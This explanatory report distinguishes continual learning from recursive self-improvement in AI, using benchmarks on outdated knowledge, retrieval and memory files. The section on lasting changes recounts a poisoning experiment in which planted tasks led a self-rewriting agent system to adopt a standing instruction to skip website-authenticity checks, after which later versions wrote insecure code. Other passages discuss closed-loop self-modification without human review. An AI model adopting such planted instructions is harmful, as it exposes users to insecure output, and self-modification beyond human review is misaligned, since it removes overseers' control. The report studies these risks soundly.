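# Recursive self-improvement and continual learning in AI: how to tell them apart and why they are confused

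## What continual learning and self-improvement mean

Today's AI models stop changing once their developers have trained them. Continual learning and recursive self-improvement are two proposed ways to overcome this limit. In continual learning, a system takes in new information and experience without losing what it learned before. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own capabilities and gets better at improving them. Researchers, companies and journalists often discuss the two together, though they can be very different.

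An assistant that answers tax questions can learn each month's rule changes, so that its answers are as reliable in December as they were in January, even though the law has changed. It is otherwise no more capable than before. A maths assistant that spends the year practising on problems it makes up and checks can become more capable, solving problems in December that it could not solve in January. But it has learned nothing new about the world, so if asked about a tax rule that changed in June, it will give the old rule. Recursive self-improvement would also require an assistant to get better at changing itself, which neither of these did.

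### The parts of a system that can change

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, developers usually follow the main training with further rounds that shape the model's behaviour. They then release the model for use, or deploy it, and its weights stop changing. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. This protects the model, since malicious users could easily corrupt one that updated on all their feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably train away some of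 its earlier abilities.

A model with frozen weights has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. To add later facts to the weights, developers must either continue training the same model or train a successor.

A deployed model can still work with facts from after its cutoff if they appear in its context window, the text it can use at one time. The window holds the user's question and whatever else the surrounding software puts there. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, had room for about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. Once text leaves the window, it no longer affects the model unless something outside the model has saved it.

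*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. The harness includes prompts, tools, memory files, libraries of reusable skills and the code that ties them together. When a chatbot seems to recall a user from last week, its harness has stored notes in a database and placed them in the context window, without changing the weights. A harness is far easier to inspect and edit than weights are, both for people and for the agent itself, which is why the survey calls changes to the harness the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

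The tax assistant's developers could therefore train the new rules into its weights, its harness could keep them in a memory file, or a user could paste them into the context window. Pasted rules work for one conversation and are not saved afterward.

### Continual learning since 1989

Research on continual learning grew out of the finding that neural networks can forget what they have learned when they are trained on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network arithmetic. They first trained it on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within five rounds, its score on the first set had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it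 was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network could not answer any of them.

People also forget old material when they learn new material, but less abruptly. French compares the network's result with an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people memorised pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then gradually forgot them as they learned new partners for the same nonsense syllables. Researchers came to use the terms "catastrophic interference" and "catastrophic forgetting" for a network's sharp loss of earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

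This happens because such a network stores everything it learns in one set of weights. Learning the ones means finding a combination of weights that gets all of them right. Training on the twos moves the weights to a different combination, and nothing in the training keeps them near one that still works for the ones. Designers could not solve the problem simply by ending the sharing of weights, because that sharing also lets a network generalise from its examples to new cases. French treats the problem as an extreme form of a dilemma in any memory, between sensitivity to new input and protection from it.

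According to Transformer, today's language models still forget despite pretraining on an enormous scale, and there is some evidence that larger models forget more. Earlier work had given some reason to expect pretraining to help. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found interference disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, since new examples then resembled old ones.

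Researchers wanted AI systems to keep what they had learned, but they also had a more ambitious aim, which was for knowledge to accumulate and for earlier learning to make later learning easier. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents with a short history of the field, traces this second aim to the "lifelong learning" work of the 1990s. Between 2016 and 2017, researchers brought both aims to deep neural networks. For instance, they mixed old examples into the new training, penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or added new parts to the network for new tasks.

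From 2023, some researchers had agents store lessons and reusable skills in the harness instead of updating the model's weights. Cost was a large part of the motive. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a large model after every session is prohibitively expensive, and that training it on a handful of recent interactions erodes its general abilities. Using the harness does not fully avoid the tradeoff between learning new tasks and preserving performance on others. In the paper's tests of three methods, those that learned the current task more readily tended to harm performance on other tasks more.

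### Recursive self-improvement since 1965

Recursive self-improvement began as an argument, decades before anyone had a system to test it on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

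Good's machine designs other machines, so his argument does not need a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a feedback process in technological development that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware could carry out together. The important feature is that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains.

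In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to a single system, "seed AI", his term for an AI that improves its own intelligence and can alter its own design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the definition that separates recursive self-improvement from ordinary self-improvement: the system must expand its capacity to improve, not just perform better on its tasks.

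At about the same time, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) formalized the idea mathematically. A Gödel machine starts with a two-part program. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that making it now would bring more expected reward over the machine's remaining life than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds a rewrite with a valid proof, the machine carries it out. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher, so it can improve how the machine finds its next rewrite.

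The machine also does not automatically accept the first rewrite that offers a small gain. Keeping the current program would include continuing the search, so a proof has to show that the rewrite is better than the alternatives that further searching might find. As a result, the machine must pass over every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time and memory to find one. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) classed the Gödel machine as a variant of exhaustive search, which he considered infeasible in practice. He knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

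Eleven years later, Chen, Wang and Qu find that parts of the loop have become engineering practice. Models revise their own answers and train on data they generated, and agents rewrite their own harnesses.

### Four terms

Staying current means keeping a system's knowledge accurate as the world changes. The tax assistant does this, but so does a chatbot that looks up the current rules on the web for every question and retains nothing afterwards.

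Continual learning means making lasting changes from new information or experience while keeping earlier knowledge and skills. The chatbot with the web search doesn't qualify because searching doesn't change it in a lasting way. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned its new sums but lost earlier knowledge, so it doesn't qualify either.

Self-improvement means that a system produces and keeps changes that raise its own measured capability. A change written by engineers may improve the system, but it isn't self-improvement. Neither is a chatbot rereading a draft and correcting a mistake, because this improves the answer without changing the chatbot. The definition includes "measured" because, as Chen, Wang and Qu put it, a system is only better according to some evaluator, such as a set of tests, a human rater or another model. Yampolskiy adds that for a general-purpose system, a gain in one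 area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is better overall.

Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also changes the improvement procedure so that later improvements are better. The improvement procedure is whatever generates, tests and accepts changes to a system, whether that is people, code or the system itself. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". In his view, buying more memory chips does not qualify because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but engineering a faster kind of memory could. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses much the same criterion, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. The maths assistant would count as recursively self-improving if, in March, it also rewrote how it invents and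 checks its practice problems and gained more from later practice as a result.

This definition is weaker than what many people have in mind. Yampolskiy writes that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make ever more substantial gains. That is a prediction about where recursion leads, and a recursive system's gains can also shrink and stop. His own example is a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. Whether a system has improved its improvement procedure is a separate question from how long it can keep doing so.

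### Narrow and wide uses

Writers do not keep to these definitions. In its narrow sense, "continual learning" means updating a model whose knowledge is out of date. In its wide sense, which *Continual Learning Exam* uses, it means getting better with experience. An agent that botches a call to a software tool, works out why and handles the tool correctly on later tasks is learning continually in the wide sense, even if nothing in the world has changed. This sense overlaps a good deal with self-improvement. Lifelong-learning researchers in the 1990s already wanted earlier learning to help with later learning, so the wide sense is not just recent marketing.

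Sources also disagree about where a change must happen to count as learning. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to the weights, so by its standard a chatbot that consults a database of notes is not learning. *Continual Learning Exam* and Chen, Huang and colleagues accept changes to the weights, the harness or both. Their definition seems more useful for agents, because a lesson stored in a file can alter an agent's later work as surely as one stored in the weights. Because these definitions differ, two people can disagree about whether the same product learns.

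"Recursive self-improvement" has an even wider range of meanings. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, surveyed the leading laboratories. Some apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to AI that does this work fully autonomously. By the broader definition, recursive self-improvement is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. By the stricter definition, it has not happened yet. Anthropic says that its model Claude now leads 26% of the company's research and development on models, but "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Elon Musk said that each model at his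 company xAI "is built by the one before it", but added in the same statement that the process was not yet fully automated.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates two meanings of the term, and the difference has little to do with how much work is automated. In "easy" recursive self-improvement, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the "hard" kind, a system changes its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals intact. The easy kind is close to what Good described, and the hard kind is nearer to seed AI. One reply to the post objects that recursive self-improvement is more of a continuum, since a coding tool that writes most of the code for its next version is already partly improving itself.

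Chen, Wang and Qu set a stricter condition than any of these. They distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed outside standard remains. A maths assistant that rewrote its own practice method but still had to pass an exam someone else set would be recursive under the definition above, but not "open-ended". They find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

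Both terms are used so loosely that the two ideas are easily confused. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a review of recursive self-improvement, includes continual learning among the existing methods that self-improving agents can use. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) presents one system, an agent that edits its own weights at night, as both recursive self-improvement and lifelong continual learning.

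### Lorica's three-way separation

Some writers have tried to separate the two ideas again. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts changes into those that vanish when the task ends, those that carry over into later interactions, and those that alter the procedures that will produce and approve future changes. This helps in judging risk, but it puts the tax assistant and the maths assistant in the same class because the changes to both carry over.

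In September 2026, Ben Lorica distinguished the two in *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, an issue of Gradient Flow, a newsletter for people who build AI applications. He uses "continual learning" broadly, for experience that makes a system better next time. He calls it "bounded self-improvement" when the system helps to turn that experience into a tested, persistent change. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger claim that the system improves the process that generates the improvements. Most of his advice concerns the middle category, and within it the harness, which the teams that build applications own and can change, test and roll back. He mentions an experiment that raised a model's pass rate from 40% to 62% without changing the model, but he does not identify it, so the figure is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

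Lorica then adds that these "are not steps on a ladder", and that a system can do any one of them without the others. This is consistent with his own wording, which has bounded self-improvement going further than continual learning and recursive self-improvement claiming more again, because one claim can be stronger than another without depending on it. If engineers prepare and install every monthly update, the tax assistant learns continually but contributes nothing to its own improvement. If the maths assistant's practice wipes out its French, it has improved itself in mathematics but failed at continual learning. And each model in a line could design a successor that is better at designing successors, even if developers trained every one from scratch and none learned anything while in use.

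Lorica's remark needs one qualification. Recursive self-improvement, as defined above, is a kind of self-improvement, so a system can't have it without improving itself. His claim holds for bounded and recursive self-improvement only if "bounded" means self-improvement in which the system doesn't change its own procedure. Continual learning and either form of self-improvement can each occur without the other.

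## How a model with frozen weights falls behind

Until the end of 2024, a tenant in Germany had to object to a landlord's notice to leave in a signed letter. Since then, an email has been enough. A language model whose training data ended in autumn 2024 may well tell a tenant who objected by email in February 2025 that the objection is invalid.

A model with frozen weights cannot store the new rule or anything it works out during use. If it finds a better way to check which statute applies, it loses that method when the conversation ends. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new memories. Continual learning would let the model learn and retain the new rule, and self-improvement would preserve the better method.

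Users often have no way of noticing the problem. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the limit the European Union set in February 2024. The model relied on older American standards that tolerate more lead, and nothing in its answer indicated that the information might be out of date.

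### Telling missing ability from outdated knowledge

A model can get a tenant's case wrong because it can't apply a statute to a set of facts, or because it correctly applies a statute that has since changed. The wrong answers may read the same, but practice would help with the first problem and new information with the second. Giving the model the current statute and asking again can show which problem it has. If it now answers correctly, it could already apply the statute and lacked only the current version.

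Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, ran a version of this check on German law, including tax law. They took provisions amended after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the two models tested, and had another model write cases whose outcome depended on the amendment. Legal experts removed the faulty cases, which left 115 questions. From memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. The researchers then built a system that read the date of the events from the question and gave the model only provisions in force on that date. With this system, accuracy rose to 83% for ChatGPT-5.1 and to between 83% and 87% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, depending on how the system picked the provisions.

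Most of the shortfall therefore came from outdated knowledge. Even the 40% overstates the model's ability, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes and random guessing would get about half of those right. None of ChatGPT-5.1's 115 answers from memory had fully correct legal reasoning, and it never declined to answer. When given the right law, both models reasoned without error in about half the cases. That is a large gain, but supplying current law did not fix the reasoning in the other half.

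Some of that remainder may be due to the retrieval system returning the wrong provisions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguish the causes of failure more finely. When a model with web search gets a question wrong, they run it again with only the documents that contain the answer. If it still fails, it lacks the ability to interpret the evidence. If it succeeds, they run it once more with those documents mixed in among the other search results. If it then fails, misleading material has distracted it. They separately check whether the original search found the necessary documents, since one failure can have several causes. Their automated diagnoses agreed closely with human ones.

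Wrong answers can also help show whether a model's knowledge is outdated. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions about who holds a position and compares each answer with a dated list of holders. A model that names the person who held the position at its training cutoff probably has outdated knowledge. One that names somebody who never held it has made a different kind of mistake, which more recent training data might not have prevented.

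In earlier work cited by Prior and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that newer models were better overall but often lost accuracy faster on events after their release.

### How accuracy falls after the cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues measured the fall in models' knowledge of recent events by asking 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They chose events that nobody could reliably have predicted and told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. They then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm to look for points where the average dropped.

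Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29% of the questions in the first period and 95% in the last. The final drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. The earlier drop suggests that the training data covered 2023 and 2024 more thinly, so a model's knowledge can be patchy for the two years before its declared cutoff.

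Declining to answer is at least honest, but some models do it much less often. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19, yet the model still attempted about two thirds of the questions after the drop. It also misstated its cutoff when asked, giving September 2021, whereas OpenAI states July 2024 and the measured drop came in September 2023.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) used more recent events and harder questions in *LiveNewsBench*. They generated questions from clusters of news articles that required combining several reports, and a person checked 200 of the questions, all about events in November and December 2025. Without internet access, nine model configurations answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 did best. Some correct answers were good inferences. For example, several models guessed that the CIA had struck a dock in Venezuela,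 apparently because the agency has a long history of covert operations.

Accuracy drops sharply on news events because a model's training data either includes reports of them or does not. Accuracy on other knowledge declines more gradually. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on current medical guidelines declined roughly in a straight line with the year of the guideline, with no sudden fall at the cutoff. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested older models on 31,510 questions about the outcomes of daily news events and found both patterns. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it. They suggest that the slow decline before the cutoff comes from a shortage of recent news in the training data. This makes sense because people keep writing about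 an event for years, and a model trained soon afterwards misses most of what they write.

The wording of the questions also affects whether a test shows a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers from a period of 26 months. Accuracy did not decline after the cutoff when a language model wrote the questions, but it did when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Steady accuracy on a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is up to date.

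### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose that 2% of the facts needed for a job change each month. After one month, 98% of the original facts still hold. After twelve months, about 78% do (0.98^12 ≈ 0.78).

Two models start the year with a skill of 0.80, meaning that each succeeds on 80% of tasks when its facts are right. The first raises its skill to 0.90 through practice over the year, but its facts are not updated. At the end of the year it succeeds on 0.90 × 0.7847, or about 0.71 of tasks. The second gains no skill, but regular updates keep its facts only a month old, so it succeeds on 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78, and is now the better model to use. The first model would have needed a perfect skill of 1.00 just to draw level. If it had reached 0.90 on the first day, it would still have fallen behind in the seventh month.

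The calculation multiplies the model's skill by the chance that its facts are current. This assumes that each task depends on one fact, that an outdated fact always ruins the task, and that the model is equally skilled whether or not its facts are current. Real jobs can turn out better or worse than this calculation predicts. A model can reach the right outcome from the wrong law, as the German questions show, and a task such as proving a theorem may not depend on any fact that changes. But if a task needs three facts that change independently, the chance that all three still hold after a year is only 48%.

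A model's skill may also depend on how current its knowledge is. Dai and colleagues also gave their models the article that contained the answer, which turned the task from prediction into reading comprehension. Accuracy approached 90%, but for most models it still declined on later articles. The researchers attributed the decline to an outdated internal picture of the world, which supplying the answer does not replace. They inferred this cause from the decline and did not test it separately, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. If they are right, multiplying the two somewhat understates how much frozen weights reduce performance.

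### Improving against a fixed test

Self-improvement requires a measured gain, but the test used to measure it can go out of date. In the illustration, the practising model could have appeared to improve all year. Its score on a test written at the start, with answers that were right at the time, would have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, while its success at the actual job would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.71.

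Published tests already go out of date. Hu and colleagues checked failed answers by hand and found that some were errors in the test, not the system. Changes in the world caused 86% of these test errors. In most of them, the correct answer had changed since someone wrote it down. A self-improving system that keeps only the changes that raise its score on such a test would reject a change that replaced an outdated answer with the current one, because that change would lower its score.

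Even a test whose answers are kept up to date may not show whether a model's knowledge is current. FreshQA has a fixed set of questions, and its maintainers revise the answers as the world changes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could answer 72% of them without internet access, compared with 21.5% of their own questions about recent news. They argue that many FreshQA answers change slowly and predictably, so a model can often answer correctly from what it learned in training. Their own questions are also harder, which must explain part of the gap. Still, a system that used its FreshQA score to judge whether it was current could overestimate how current it is.

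Training on a fixed test can also reinforce a bad habit. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier tests of changing knowledge, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so training on these tests would reward a model for simply trusting the newest document. But sometimes an older rule applies. Prior and colleagues include the case of a German police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge was available to authorise it. The order was unlawful because police have been able to order such samples themselves only since August 2017, so a model that applies the newest law gets the case wrong.

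How much this matters depends on what the system practises. The maths assistant can train against a fixed proof checker for years without harm, because valid proofs stay valid. A coding agent that practised on a copy of last year's software would learn to call functions that the software's maintainers had since renamed.

### Search and retrieval

Developers most often work around frozen weights by letting the model search the web or a chosen collection of documents and placing what it finds in the context window. This works well for recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on fresh news over 14 days and found that they answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Other tests show gains of very different sizes.

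| Test | Model | Correct from memory | Correct with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of November and December 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10% | 84.5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74% |
| Fast-changing facts (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 49% | 70% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 65% |
| Amended German law (Prior and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% |

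The answers to the news questions don't change once the event is over, so the model mainly has to find a good report. When facts keep changing, the web holds old versions alongside the current one. Hu and colleagues found that the two best systems in their test failed mainly after retrieving the evidence they needed, because conflicting pages misled them. One example is the record for Album of the Year wins. One page reports a tie between Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, and a newer page names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. To answer correctly, the model has to reject the first page as outdated and the second as answering a different question.

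Better retrieval can replace part of that judgement. In the German tests, ChatGPT-5.1 gained only 7 percentage points from searching the web but 43 from a collection of statutes filtered by date. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter on a subset of their questions, accuracy dropped substantially. However, few fields have a complete, dated record of their rules, and someone has to maintain such a record.

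The quality of the search software also affects results, largely independently of the model's knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the recent news questions with the search program that Zhang and colleagues wrote, but 40% with Anthropic's own search service. GPT-5.2 answered 74% with their program and 90% with OpenAI's service. Anthropic's and OpenAI's services had no fixed limit on searches, so the comparison is loose.

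Even with good search, the model must look up the same rule again for every user, and it must first detect that the answer could have changed. The question about lead in the blood, for example, included no date or request for the latest limit.

### Long context and memory files

With a long enough context window, developers can skip the search and supply a whole rulebook. This fills gaps in the model's knowledge for the length of a conversation, if someone has chosen the right documents and the model can find the relevant passage. A few examples in the context can also teach the model a new notation or pattern. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, and that forming new ones would probably require changing the weights.

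Memory files let a model keep what it learns after a conversation ends. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a simple version. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window, along with longer documentation that it can open when needed. The post uses invented figures to estimate how long the space for notes would last. A window of 1 million tokens, with half reserved for the current task, leaves 500,000 for notes. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the space lasts 50 days. If it can manage with 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts more than a year.

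Space may be a smaller problem than writing useful notes. To write one, a model has to work out what it knows from the conversation that a fresh copy of itself would not know, then guess how that copy will react to the note. According to the post, early memory features saved irrelevant details, and some models still bring up notes where they don't belong. Notes can also go out of date. A memory file that recorded the signature rule for tenants in 2024 would preserve the mistake unless something prompted the model to revise it.

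Changes to a harness can also harm earlier abilities, so *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) tests each update before adopting it. The model drafts a new version of its harness from recent experience, and this replaces the current version only if a separate evaluation shows that it performs better and preserves earlier successes.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that notes mostly give a model the right information, and says that real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. The second claim seems too strong if it is meant to cover the whole system, because a harness can also store tools and procedures that let the same model complete tasks it used to fail. The claim is true of the model inside the harness, whose own abilities don't change while its weights are frozen.

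### Retraining and successor models

Continuing to train the existing model on recent text costs much less than starting again, but it brings back the risk of forgetting. A legal model, for example, can lose the older rules that still govern older cases. Continued training may also recover only part of the accuracy that models lose on later text, as it did in a 2022 study of eight tasks by Luu and colleagues. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about language models trained on historical Polish text, recounts that study and cites earlier evidence that making a model larger does not solve the problem. Those studies used much older models, so they show that the problem is real but not how large it is today.

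A successor model is the most complete of these repairs because it can bring both newer facts and greater ability. It is also the slowest and most expensive. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues cite estimates that training a model on the scale of GPT-4.5 costs tens of millions of dollars. A successor is also already behind on the day it comes out, and its weights are frozen from then on. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared in May 2025, five months after the last drop that Pęzik and colleagues detected in its knowledge. For gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, the gap was nearly two years. At the illustrative rate of 2% a month, about a tenth of the facts would have changed over the shorter gap and more than a third over the longer one.

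A new model doesn't automatically inherit what its predecessor learned in use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that the new model take over the old one's notes and compress them, so that it keeps what the old model learned from, for example, answering a company's phones. One reply to the post suggests publishing such notes on the open web, where developers will collect them as training data for the next generation. That would get the lessons into the weights after a delay of months, but a company could hardly publish its confidential files.

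## Working out what an update changes

Search, memory files, continued training and successor models can all lead a chatbot to give the current rule on tenants' objections, but they change different things. Four questions, asked in order, help to show whether an update is continual learning, self-improvement, recursive self-improvement or none of these:

1. Where does the new information come from?
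2. Who designs the change, and who accepts it?
3. Does the change last?
4. Does it alter what the system knows, what it can do, or how it improves?

The answers depend on what counts as the system. The same update can look different for a model alone, the model with its harness, and the company that trains it, so it is best to define the system first. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, offers a workable rule. An outside process, such as a training server or a coding agent, counts as part of the robot if the robot's improvement procedure calls on it and it writes into what the robot retains.

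### Where the new information comes from

An update can draw on the outside world, on people, or on material that the system generates, such as the maths assistant's practice problems. A system can learn about an amended law only from the first two sources.

For robots, the source of feedback matters even when the environment doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues list real trials, physics simulators, learned models that predict what will happen next, people, and signals inside the robot. Only real trials show how the robot's actions turn out. The survey treats a change as physically grounded if it rests on real trials or on simulators, which approximate contact and motion, but not if it rests only on the robot's predictions, on people or on internal signals. A robot that practised only against its own predictions could learn actions that succeed only where those predictions are wrong.

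A system can learn continually from information it did not gather itself. In *Continual Learning Exam*, "experience" includes examples and feedback that people supply as well as records of what the agent did.

### Who designs the change and who accepts it

Self-improvement also requires the system to produce the change. Chen, Wang and Qu sort systems by who or what checks that change. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies changes without human review. Most of the work they survey has a human on the loop.

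Their scale measures who or what accepts an update, which may not be who or what designed it. An engineer may write a fix that an automatic test accepts, or an agent may write one that an engineer approves, but only the agent's fix is a step towards self-improvement.

Sources disagree about whether a system can count as recursively self-improving if people approve its changes. Zhou and colleagues require that no person write into the robot's weights, harness or improvement procedure, and they assign their lowest level to systems that rely on people to intervene or label data during improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows human approval. The looser rule seems better for classification, since a company could drop the approval step without changing how the system devises its improvements. Who approves the changes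 still matters a great deal for safety and is worth recording separately.

*Continual Learning Exam* has a finer, five-tier scale for how much an agent decides. In the first tier, predefined rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and how it stores the result. In the second, the agent makes these decisions itself within a familiar kind of task, and in the third it adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields. In the fourth it also designs its own research, and in the fifth it also chooses which problems to research. The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex in the first tier, with signs of the second. An agent in the third tier is close to revising its own improvement procedure. But the tiers measure autonomy, and an agent could adapt its way of learning without learning any better.

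### Whether the change lasts

It helps to specify what a lasting change must outlive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recommends declaring a reset, a point at which the context, the surroundings and the task all start afresh, and then looking at what survives. Its example is RoboMonkey, a robot system that samples several possible actions and checks them before it moves. This can rescue the current attempt, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next one.

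Whether a system has learned can depend on the choice of reset. A coding agent that remembers its failed attempts until the user closes the session has learned across attempts but not across sessions. A claim that a product "learns" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reset.

Harmful changes can last too. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that led the system to add a standing instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. Continual learning also requires earlier knowledge and skills to last.

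### Whether it alters knowledge, ability or the improvement procedure

To tell whether a system lacks knowledge or ability, researchers can supply the current facts and ask again, as Prior and colleagues did with German law. Recognising a change to the improvement procedure is harder, because where a system stores a change does not determine what the change does. For example, a prompt is part of an agent's ability if it tells the agent how to do its tasks, but part of its improvement procedure if it tells the agent which experiences to learn from. Similarly, a robot's predictive model is part of its ability if the robot plans with it, but part of its improvement procedure if the robot uses it only to generate practice.

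Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches, and they imagine three ways for it to respond:

- It adds an instruction to run the tests before submitting, tries this on other coding tasks and keeps it. Its later work changes, but its way of learning does not.
- It changes the rule that selects examples for its training, so that more corrected cases of missed tests get in. This changes how it learns from then on.
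- It changes the procedure that produces such selection rules. Where it used to adjust a single rule according to a count of failures, it now searches over several candidate rules.

Under Pu and colleagues' definition, only the last response is recursive. They divide a system into its policy (how it does its tasks), its "inductive bias" (the choices that govern how it learns the policy) and the function that revises those choices. For them, recursive self-improvement requires the system to revise that function and reuse it. Under this report's definition, the changed selection rule also qualifies if it makes later improvements better, because choosing what to train on is part of generating changes. Zhou and colleagues use the same threshold.

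The stricter version excludes systems that can change how they learn only by a method people designed. Its weakness is that the search over candidate rules also follows a procedure, and someone could require that procedure to change too, and so on at each higher level. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this regress because its proof searcher is part of the program it can rewrite. For existing systems, naming the part that changed is probably clearer than arguing over how many levels "recursive" requires.

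Some changes inside an improvement procedure leave the procedure itself unchanged. For example, after each new batch of trials, a robot in training may refit the model that judges whether it has succeeded. Zhou and colleagues treat this as running the existing procedure, because the method of fitting stays the same. Revising the procedure would mean changing something like the training objective, the update rule or the criterion for choosing practice tasks, and using the changed version in later rounds.

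### The update operator

*Continual Learning Exam* expresses all this in one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts updates, θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness retains, and e is the experience available for learning. The operator U is the rule that turns these into new weights and a new harness state. Continued training on German tenancy law changes θ. A note about the law in a memory file changes s. A web search that saves nothing leaves both as they were, so it isn't an update at all. For a model with frozen weights, the equation becomes

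Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and everything the agent learns has to go into the harness.

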